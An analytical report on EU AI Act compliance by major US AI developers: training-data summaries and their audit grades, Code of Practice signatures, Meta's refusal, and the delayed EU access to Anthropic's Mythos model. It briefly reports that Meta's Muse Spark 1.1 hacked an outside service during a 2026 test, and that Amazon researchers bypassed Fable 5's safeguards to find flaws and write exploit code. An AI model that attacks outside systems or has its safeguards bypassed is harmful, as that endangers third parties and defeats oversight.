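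The chapter ties the duty to formal requests, chiefly under Article 91, which the Commission could not enforce until August 2026. In the first year, a signatory could therefore complete a form for every model and send none of them without breaking its commitment. Companies may have shared some of this information informally. No request for a completed form has become public since August 2026, and none of the seven companies is known to have delivered a form. Signatories must publish contact details for such requests, and OpenAI presumably does this through the request form on its AI Act help page.

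Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a good example of what a completed form could add. Anthropic has published the model's name, release date and general types of training data. It has not disclosed the parameter count or architecture, and it does not appear to have published exact figures for training compute, training time, energy use or amount of training data. The AI Office may already know some of this, since a notification under Article 52 would normally contain a compute estimate, and the Model Report must describe the architecture. But it may well need the form to learn the parameter count, the energy use, the amount of data and how Anthropic got the rights to data from third parties.

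### What the public summary must contain

Every provider must publish a training-data summary, whether or not it has signed the Code, and the AI Office gets the same text as the public. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, the summary is due by the time the model enters the EU market, and a company that fails to publish one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

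Under the Act, the summary is meant to help people with a legitimate interest, especially copyright holders, enforce their rights. It should therefore be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", according to a recital quoted in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. In the six-page template, companies must identify the model, give the approximate size of its training data, and describe the public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data (text or images that other models generated). They must also explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

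The most contested item is the list of crawled websites. Companies must name the top 10% of the domains they crawled, by the amount of content they took. Smaller companies must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that the template did not make clear whether the 10% applied to each type of content, such as text or images, or to all content together. He thought this vagueness might tempt companies to disclose less.

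Even a complete summary would leave a lot out. Open Future, which had proposed its own version of the template, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office had replaced exact figures with broad ranges. Maynard, who compiled a dataset of the summaries, found that they report each size as one of three bands, so a single summary can't reveal much and the summaries are useful when compared. They may also matter less as training methods change. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, notes that the latest reasoning models depend more on synthetic data, often taken from other models, and that the copyright rules don't cover material a model retrieves after training.

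### The first year

The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began, so companies had some excuse for missing the first deadlines. They had less excuse by 12 January 2026, when an exhaustive search described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only five summaries. None came from a major provider, although several major providers had released new models.

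Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the model card's brief passage on training data, which mentions categories such as data Google acquires or generates in its business and AI-generated synthetic data. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published a training-data summary in early March 2026. Google has since published one for Gemini 3 Pro, apparently more than three months late.

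This was the background to the AI Office official's complaint that larger providers were hesitant to share information, which *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 24 March. Outsiders could see that the summaries were missing, but they could not check what else companies were sharing with the AI Office. It seems unlikely, though, that companies which hadn't published a compulsory six-page form were sending the Office much that was optional.

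More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. In mid-2026, Maynard counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Maynard found no forms from Anthropic or xAI, which appeared to be still describing their data in ordinary prose.

### The August 2026 audit

The most thorough check comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work. The lab's *Methodology* breaks the template into 242 questions, such as whether the company names itself and whether its links work, and gives each a weight from 1 to 25. If a section had only two questions, weighted 25 and 1, a company that answered only the one weighted 1 would score 1 out of 26, or about 4%.

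The questions produce two scores. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness measures whether readers can find it and understand it. A score of 60 earns a C+, 50 a C and 40 a D+. The researchers chose the weights themselves and call the choice subjective. They also assume that what a company writes is true unless the summary contradicts itself, so a company that lied consistently could get a good grade.

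On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 public training-data summaries, 38 of which the researchers had scored. They judged that another 20 models should have had one. Most summaries got around a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The researchers concluded that most providers were ticking boxes to avoid real compliance.

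The numbers have since grown, and the AI Accountability Lab's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* scores 64 of the summaries out of 100. The table has one recent model from each of the seven American companies. Its last column covers the section on public datasets, where companies must list the large collections they used.

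| Company | Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Transparency about public datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | 71 | 62 | 51 |
| Microsoft | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 70 | 50 | 54 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 66 | 47 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 53 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | 57 | 48 | 36 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 57 | 51 | 7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 53 | 48 | 32 |

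For comparison, the French company Pleias scored 97 on both measures for its best summary. The comparison is a little unfair because Pleias trains on openly licensed text and has much less to hide, but it shows that a company can fill in the template properly. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have identical scores in every section, which suggests that OpenAI reuses most of the text. The lowest score went to Microsoft's summary for Phi-4, an older model whose summary was not due until August 2027. Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing summaries for several such models early.

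Many of the August findings concern American companies. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and the researchers found Google's and Anthropic's pages more or less by accident. Google used one document for a whole family of models, even where the models differed significantly. Anthropic published separate summaries for related models, and these often showed important differences, but it also wrote vaguely that "some data" dated from before a certain point. Microsoft wrote that it "may" take certain steps to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material.

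No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but not which version, so a publisher can't look up whether its pages were included. All seven models in the table scored either 24 or 39 for the usefulness of the section on crawled data.

The count of missing summaries is less reliable than the scores because several releases can legally count as one model, and outsiders usually can't tell which ones do. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, is on the tracker's list of 46 models, but it came out just after the duty began and may legally be a version of the older Opus 4. In that case, Anthropic has until August 2027 to publish a summary. The researchers call the list preliminary and acknowledge that OpenAI may not owe a separate summary for GPT-5.6 Sol if its base model is GPT-5.6 Luna, which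 has one. Google has 14 models on the list, Anthropic has 6, OpenAI has 4, and Amazon and Microsoft have one each. xAI and Meta, the two companies that did not sign the transparency chapter, have none.

Companies and the AI Office responded to the audit in an article by the news outlet Euractiv, whose headline described AI labs as "at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures". The headline implies that the companies consider their summaries good enough and that the Office disagrees. The AI Accountability Lab, citing Euractiv, says the Office is investigating compliance. Later in August, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright. According to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions.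 A company could therefore have avoided a letter by publishing a poor summary and answering the informal questions.

### Trade secrets

The companies argue for disclosing little because the choice of training data is a large part of what makes one model better than another. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called this data one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. OpenAI published the exact composition of the data for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4, and Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) attributes the change to competition. A rival that knew the mix of sources, the amounts and the filtering methods could avoid many expensive experiments.

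Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable argument against publishing the Model Documentation Form, but a weak one against giving it to the AI Office. Article 78 obliges the Office to protect trade secrets. Under the form, national authorities receive less precise figures, and customers, who might also be competitors, receive hardly any. Documents could still be leaked or hacked, and the risk grows with the number of people who can see them. The on-request rule limits that risk because the Office can only ask for what it needs.

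Article 78 doesn't protect the public summary, so the argument for secrecy is stronger there. But under the template, companies already give sizes in bands and can describe many private third-party datasets in general terms, unless the datasets are publicly known. The summaries are often weakest on information that least needs to be secret. Google scored 6 and xAI scored 7 for their accounts of public datasets, which anyone can download. A competitor might learn something from the selection of datasets, but very little from the version number of a Common Crawl archive or the name of a company's web crawler, which website owners can generally see in their server logs.

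Fear of lawsuits may explain these gaps better. Publishers could use a list of crawled domains to work out whom to sue, and the summary is meant to help them enforce their rights. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the August audit found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. None of the summaries mentioned any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* described the proposed template as a battleground between developers and copyright holders. If companies mainly fear lawsuits, they should be more willing to give the details to the AI Office in confidence than to publish them, but the Office would have to request them.

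## The American signatories, xAI's partial signature and Meta's refusal

Only companies that signed the Code's safety chapter must give the AI Office a framework and Model Reports, while every provider must publish a summary of its training data. Signing should therefore greatly affect what the Office learns about risk, but barely affect what anyone learns about training data.

### Who has signed

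In September 2026, the European Commission's public list had 21 signatories of the whole Code, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. The American signatories of the whole Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and two makers of business software, ServiceNow and WRITER. The list doesn't give signing dates, but the Commission published the first version of the list on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. According to MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025), that version already included IBM and all six large American developers that have signed all or part of the Code.

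Most of the seven companies had announced their decisions in the preceding weeks. MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025) and The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) help date these announcements.

| Company | Position | Date in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Would sign if the AI Board approved the text | By 18 July |
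| Microsoft | "Likely" to sign | 18 July |
| Meta | Would not sign | 18 July |
| Anthropic | Intended to sign | By 22 July |
| Google | Would sign | 30 July |
| xAI | Would sign one chapter | 31 July |
| Amazon | On the first list | 1 August |

Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed the Code, but several other American companies also offer models in the EU without having signed, including the chipmaker Nvidia, the software company Adobe, the image generator Midjourney and the start-up Thinking Machines. The large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, have not signed either. All of them can still sign, since the Code sets no deadline.

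A company can sign the safety chapter even if it has no model with systemic risk. The Commission then expects it to specify which of its models it will apply the chapter to. Some of the 21 signatories therefore probably don't have to send the AI Office any Model Reports.

### What a signature changes

The Commission checks whether signatories are doing what the Code says, but if a company hasn't signed, it first has to decide whether the company's own approach satisfies the Act, which is more work for both sides. To find out whether a signatory tested a model properly, for example, the AI Office can go through the Code's list of required evidence and see what the company hasn't provided. For Meta, it would have to start from the Act's phrase about state-of-the-art evaluation, read Meta's explanation of its methods and decide whether they suffice.

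According to the European Commission, companies that sign the Code are open about their measures and get more trust in return. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the duties that chapter covers. The Commission also expects to need details from companies outside the Code about how they modify their models after release.

Signing also has a drawback, because the Commission can check a signatory's dozens of specific promises one by one, while a company outside the Code has vaguer duties that leave more room for argument. The Commission has the same powers over both and can impose the same maximum fine, according to WSGR Data Advisor's account of the enforcement rules.

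The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated text, so a company that signed the 2025 version has not committed itself to the next one.

### What the companies said about signing

OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the Code in its current form, which the Board did. Most of OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* is about data centres, education and start-up funds. In it, OpenAI asks the EU to "flip the script" from regulation to building. In the part on safety, OpenAI presents the Code as an extension of what it already did, and lists its system cards, its Preparedness Framework, a website with safety test results and its network of outside testers.

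Anthropic was the most supportive of the four companies that commented. It wrote that the Code advances principles it had long supported, and it singled out the mandatory Safety and Security Frameworks, which it said build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Its main request was for the flexibility to keep revising that policy as it learned. It had already done so several times in under two years, most recently to clarify which attackers its security standard was meant to stop. The Code allows such revisions and requires a changelog with each one, so frequent revisions would give the AI Office more documentation.

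On 18 July, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters, "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents" (Foo, 2025, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*). He also welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Microsoft was on the list of signatories two weeks later.

Google signed despite reservations. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warned that departures from EU copyright law, "steps that slow approvals" and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back the development and use of AI in Europe. Google said prompt deployment could raise the EU's economic output by 8% a year by 2034.

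Google's complaint about approvals is hard to interpret because the AI Office doesn't approve models. Google may have meant its own internal approvals, which the Code lengthens, for instance because outside evaluators need time to work.

The concern about trade secrets has more substance, because the Code doesn't allow companies to redact a Model Report for commercial reasons, so Google has to trust the AI Office's confidentiality rules. Google did not name the requirements it objected to or say that it would withhold anything, but a company with this concern has a reason to read its commitments narrowly. Google's thin training-data summary may reflect such a reading, but it could also reflect a fear of lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of what Google puts into confidential documents.

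None of these statements described what the company expected to give the AI Office in confidence. A year later, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) reviewed the company's work to date, including its public frameworks, system cards and help pages for customers. It mentions work with the American and British government institutes that test AI models, and with EU and national cybersecurity agencies, but no exchange of documents with the AI Office. A public relations post would not necessarily mention one, but OpenAI was writing about its compliance with a Code that requires it to send the AI Office documents regularly, and confirming that it had done so would have been good publicity.

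### xAI's single chapter

xAI announced its decision on 31 July 2025, in a post on X. The company said that it supports AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright rules were an over-reach. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, adds that xAI did not respond when Reuters asked whether it would sign the other two chapters. More than a year later, it still hasn't.

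Signing the safety chapter was an unusual choice if xAI mainly wanted to avoid giving information to the AI Office, because that chapter is by far the most demanding of the three. xAI thereby promised to give the office its complete framework, a Model Report on each new model with systemic risk, and reports of serious incidents within the Code's deadlines.

So on paper, the AI Office should learn as much about the risks of Grok, xAI's family of models, as about those of ChatGPT or Claude. No public information confirms that xAI has sent a framework or a Model Report, but the same is true of the companies that signed in full.

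xAI has to use what the European Commission calls "alternative adequate means" to show that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It still has to document its models, but it has not promised the businesses that build on them an answer within 14 days, as signatories of the transparency chapter have. Much of what the Office would want from the technical documentation, such as the architecture and the training method, also belongs in the Model Report, so the Office loses less here than xAI's customers do.

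xAI has more freedom on copyright. The Code adds concrete measures to the copyright policy that the Act requires, and Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice* mentions two, a ban on training on pirated material and a duty to respect requests from writers and artists to leave out their work. xAI can write its own policy, but it can't ignore the underlying law. A refusal to sign the chapter therefore wouldn't make it legal to train on works whose owners have validly opted out.

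Because xAI signed only in part, it should also, unlike the full signatories, submit an explanation of its own measures on transparency and copyright. It is not known whether xAI has done so.

The training-data summary is the only item outsiders can check. xAI had not published one when Maynard surveyed the field in mid-2026 for *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, but it has since published one for Grok 4.5. Maynard notes that Grok is in the top band for the amount of text, above 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). That band also includes Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as well as SmolLM3, an open model with only three billion parameters. xAI's summary scored the same for transparency as the one for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although Anthropic signed the transparency chapter.

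### Why Meta refused

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the Code. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that it would throttle the development and release of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

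Kaplan cited a letter from 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Bosch, SAP and Siemens, to support his position. The citation appears in a longer version of his post in TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says*. But the letter asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", a request for more time rather than a different Code. The EU later delayed part of the Act, but not the duties of companies like Meta.

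Meta criticised the Act well before the Code was finished. It called the law unpredictable, and in February 2025 its public policy director complained that European users got delayed or watered-down products. Meta also rejected the compromise of signing only part of the Code. According to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), the Commission had already clarified that companies could opt out of individual chapters. xAI did so two weeks later.

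In response, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Bloomberg that companies that don't sign "will have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and may face more regulatory scrutiny, according to Engadget.

Kaplan was at least partly right that the Code goes beyond the Act. Random samples of test results and forecasts of the next risk tier, for instance, appear only in the Code. The Commission's best answer is that the Act's duties are too general to follow without more detail. Article 55 requires a company to assess and reduce systemic risks, and someone has to work out what that involves. The Code sets out one way to do it, and Meta was free to propose another.

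That freedom is limited, though. If Meta used the Commission's suggested point-by-point comparison to explain itself, it would have to justify each departure from the Code, which it rejected on the grounds that it went beyond the law. If the AI Office treated every departure as a failing, the Code would be compulsory in practice, and Kaplan's complaint would look much stronger. No public decision yet shows how strict the Office will be.

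The argument about legal uncertainty seems weaker. Kaplan doesn't say in his statement which provisions are unclear. Some are, such as the rule that each company proposes its own level of acceptable risk, and signing doesn't bring a presumption of conformity. But a company that refuses the Code must work from the text of the Act, which is even less certain. The Commission also published its guidelines for providers on the day of Kaplan's post, and these settled several questions about which models the rules cover. A company might rationally prefer a vague duty because a precise one is easier to break, but that is an argument about legal exposure more than about uncertainty.

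GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that Meta had the highest rate of delayed or withheld releases of any company in its dataset, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so the Act can't explain all of these delays and withheld releases. GovAI also found that delays had generally become rarer, perhaps in part because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. If so, detailed guidance can speed up releases, which is roughly the case for having a Code.

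### What Meta avoided and what it still owes

By refusing, Meta avoided the Code's formats, its deadlines and its automatic deliveries. It did not avoid the duties underneath.

| Subject | What Meta avoided | What Meta still owes if its model has systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Nothing | A notice to the Commission within two weeks |
| Safety framework | Required contents, including risk tiers and forecasts; delivery within five business days | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks, by its own method |
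| Report on each model | A Model Report by launch, and regular updates | State-of-the-art testing, and evidence of it on request |
| Technical documentation | The Code's rules on how to keep and share it | Up-to-date documentation for the AI Office and business customers |
| Training-data summary | Nothing | A public summary on the Commission's template |
| Copyright | The Code's specific measures | A policy for complying with EU law |
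| Serious incidents | The Code's fixed deadlines | A report "without undue delay" |
| Proof of compliance | Monitoring of its adherence to the Code | An explanation of its own measures |

The last row matters most for what the AI Office learns. If Meta took the Commission's suggestion and compared its practices with every measure in the Code, the Office might know nearly as much about Meta as about a signatory. If Meta sent a few general pages, the Office would have to ask for the rest, and since August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that this power covers any provider of a general-purpose model, and that incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. But the Office can only demand documents that exist, and Meta has no obligation to write a Model Report. The Office would therefore have to work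 out which underlying test results and internal assessments to request.

Meta can't avoid these duties by making its models free to download. The Act exempts open-source models from the technical documentation requirement if their weights (the model's learned numbers), architecture and information on use are public, and if the licence doesn't ban commercial use or cap the number of users. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, as The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* explains. The copyright policy and the training-data summary are compulsory for all models, open-source or not.

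### Meta's 2026 models

Meta released the first version of Muse Spark, its current family of models, in April 2026 without publishing its weights. It has since released version 1.3. Meta still plans to publish the weights of version 1.2 but has not decided whether to publish those of version 1.3.

Muse Spark is very probably a model with systemic risk, though outsiders cannot confirm this because there is no public list of such models. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video combined, and for audio, or at least 30 trillion in total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 56 billion parameters would cross the threshold of 10^25 operations in a single pass through that much data. Leading models are usually much larger. Meta could still argue that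 Muse Spark is not among the most advanced models, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has called version 1.3 competitive with Claude Fable 5.1.

The summary is the only document about Muse Spark that Meta is known to have produced for the AI Act. It names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the provider and gives 8 April 2026 as the date the model entered the EU market. Verdict reported at the time that services running on Muse Spark would start in the United States and reach other countries later. Meta may have counted some early form of access in Europe or used the global launch date to be safe. The summary covers data collected up to June 2026, two months after that date, so it must include later versions of the model.

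Meta's completed template gives little information about training data. The section on large public datasets calls for names, but Meta gives none and refers to a mix of public data, licensed data and information from its own products. It uses the same sentence to describe its text, images and audio. For the most important websites it crawled, Meta sends readers to a page about its crawlers. The most informative answers concern user data. Meta confirms that it trained the model on people's interactions with its AI and on data from Facebook and Instagram. Maynard considers the user data section the part of the template most likely to yield information that a marketing page wouldn't.

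Meta answers "No" to the template's question about whether it has signed the Code, which includes commitments to respect copyright opt-outs. It then has to describe the measures it took to respect them, which was a natural place to show that a company can comply by other means. Meta instead repeats that its policy is to provide information about its crawlers on its developer website. Elsewhere in the document, it says that the crawlers are designed to respect standard web protocols, which presumably include the files that website owners use to keep crawlers out. That is a relevant measure, but Meta doesn't explain how it works or whether the companies that supplied it with data followed the same rule.

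Apart from the summary, nothing public shows that Meta has notified the Commission of Muse Spark, explained how it complies or sent any document about the model's risks. At the April launch, Meta mentioned improvements to its risk and security frameworks but did not connect them with the EU. Meta was almost certainly required to notify the Commission. The duty to report incidents could also apply, since Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside service during a test in 2026. Meta may have met all these duties confidentially.

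In the summer of 2026 Meta signed a different code, the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content, which deals with labelling images, text and other material made with AI. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, took this as a sign that Meta had come to see the European approach as intelligent. That seems too generous, because more than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code by the time its rules took effect, according to the European Commission, and Meta would have stood out by refusing. The labelling code also doesn't commit Meta to telling the AI Office anything about how it tests its models. Meta's position on the general-purpose Code hasn't changed. Meta said in its summary, last updated on 8 July, that it is not a signatory, and it was still missing from the Commission's list in September.

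### Does signing predict fuller disclosure?

Signatories and non-signatories can be compared directly only on their training-data summaries, because both fill in the same public template. Among the seven large American companies, the full signatories' summaries score somewhat higher for transparency in the AI Accountability Lab's overview, averaging 65 out of 100, compared with 55 for xAI and Meta. The averages for usefulness are nearly the same, at 52 and 50.

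Even the gap in transparency may not mean much. One side has only two companies, so a single good or bad summary can change the result. The gap also disappears once other American companies are included. The table uses the letter grades from the AI Accountability Lab's tracker.

| Company | Signed | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nothing | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
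| Adobe | Nothing | Firefly | C+ | B+ |
| Thinking Machines | Nothing | Inkling | C+ | C+ |
| Amazon | Whole Code | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Microsoft | Whole Code | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | C+ | C |
| Google | Whole Code | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | Whole Code | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Safety chapter | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Whole Code | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
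| Meta | Nothing | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Midjourney | Nothing | Image and video models | D | D+ |

Three companies that signed nothing did as well as or better than every full signatory in the table, and a fourth came last. Results are just as mixed in Europe, where Pleias, a signatory, has the best grades of all, but the Swiss AI Initiative gets an A and an A+ without having signed. A commitment to open models seems to predict a good summary better than signing does.

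All 46 models on the tracker's list of missing summaries come from companies that signed the whole Code, probably because of how the researchers searched. In August, the AI Accountability Lab complained that it had found a summary from only one Chinese company, and it named Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi among those with recent models. None of these four is on the list, so the list isn't evidence that non-signatories are more diligent. It does show that signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company will comply with even a simple public duty.

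Maynard argues that timing explains more than attitude, since companies that had recently released a new model had to publish a summary, while most of the others could wait until August 2027. Timing accounts for some of the summaries missing in mid-2026, but not Anthropic's, which was due as soon as Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026. Meta, which had rejected the Code, published a summary on the official template before Anthropic did.

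A signature should matter much more for risk documents, but there is no evidence about what Meta has given the AI Office in place of a framework and Model Reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and both still received formal requests for information in 2026.

The clearest public benefit of signing is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Meta has published nothing comparable for the EU. It is difficult to know how much signing contributed to the framework, since California's law would have required OpenAI to publish one anyway. Companies that already publish their safety policies also have less to lose by signing.

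## Anthropic's Mythos and Europe's five-month wait for access

Anthropic had signed the whole Code, but the EU did not get early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in early April 2026. The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it to only about 50 organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. No EU institution was among them, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not confirm a test of any Mythos model until September.

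News reports on the case often use the word "access" for both use of the model and information about it. ENISA was to use the model for cyber defence. The AI Office, which supervises Anthropic, needed to know what risks the model posed and what Anthropic had done about them. Either body could get what it needed while the other was still waiting.

### The Commission's talks with Anthropic

Outside tests supported Anthropic's description of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, and was the only one ever to have finished the attack, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS.

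EU authorities had much less information. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code, but in April outsiders could not tell whether those conversations covered Mythos. Germany's cybersecurity agency had learned something from Anthropic about how the model worked but had not been able to test it. On 17 April, the Commission confirmed that it was discussing Anthropic's models with the company, including the cyber models not yet available in the EU.

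The first documented transfer of information came in early May. *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (Brice and Strupczewski, 2026) quotes the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, as saying on 4 May that Commission representatives had met Anthropic and heard "technical details around cyber capabilities and the risk" of the model. Banks were a particular worry. No European bank had Mythos Preview, while some of the largest American ones did.

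Two days later, the European Parliament's internal market committee debated Mythos. Anthropic did not attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee that her office had talked with Anthropic but had no access to the model (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The same month, 30 members of Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen asking for ENISA to be given access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic by 11 May (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

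Commission officials then planned a trip to San Francisco to learn more and ask for access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the two sides met on 29 May and that Anthropic then invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA. The agency was to join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The reported offer did not include the AI Office.

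ENISA still had no access. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández cites a source who said the two sides now had to agree on terms and the EU had to set up a secure way to use the model. A source at ENISA said access was not yet confirmed.

### The American export order

On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and gave Glasswing partners the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 as an upgrade from Mythos Preview. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign national use it, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

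The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work, and that every other model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same code.

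Before the order, the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had long held that using cloud software from abroad does not count as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order relied partly on rules against supplying foreign military intelligence, which are tied to countries such as China and Russia, but it required a licence for ENISA's staff in Greece just as it would for a Chinese military agency. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to have the order set aside.

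Euronews reported on 15 June that the Commission had said such controls "should not be discriminatory" (*US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Some early Glasswing members kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) names two, Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, both American. It also reports that the order cut off ENISA's access. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a comment by the Brussels think tank CEPS, also lists ENISA among the organisations that had received Mythos.

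Both were probably treating the offer as if it had already taken effect. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access". The order had therefore blocked an arrangement that was still under negotiation, before ENISA had working access.

By then, the US government had lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on its other partners, including international ones.

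Anthropic appeared before the parliamentary committee on 14 July, but it sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff, instead of the head of public policy the committee had asked for. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that one committee member said afterwards that Anthropic clearly didn't care about Europe. Greenberg described the company's talks with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA as constructive.

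On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA "has been granted access to Mythos 5 and is now testing it", according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. The UK's AI Security Institute reportedly did not get version 5.1 either.

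### Why it took five months

The export controls were in force for only 18 days. Anthropic took about seven weeks to make an offer before they began, and ENISA waited up to ten more weeks after they ended. The controls can't explain the first delay, but American policy may have contributed to both. Schaefer reported in May that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, and Anthropic said in its announcements that it was expanding the programme in consultation with the US government, so the company may not have felt free to grant access.

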